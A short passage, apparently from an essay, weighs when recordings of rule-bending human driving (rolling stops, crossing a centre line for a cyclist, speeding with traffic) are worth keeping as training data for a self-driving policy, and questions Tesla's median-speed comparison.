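Predictability is a poor reason to keep a recording of a rolling stop at an empty junction, because a full stop there would surprise nobody. The case for keeping the recording is stronger when another car is close behind, although braking early and gently would warn its driver. The case is stronger still when a driver crosses a centre line to give a child on a bicycle more room, because deleting that recording could make the policy more dangerous.

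Speeding with the traffic is harder to judge. A car going slower than the traffic may prompt other drivers to overtake, but a faster car needs more distance to stop and hits harder. Tesla's comparison with the median speed does not measure either effect.
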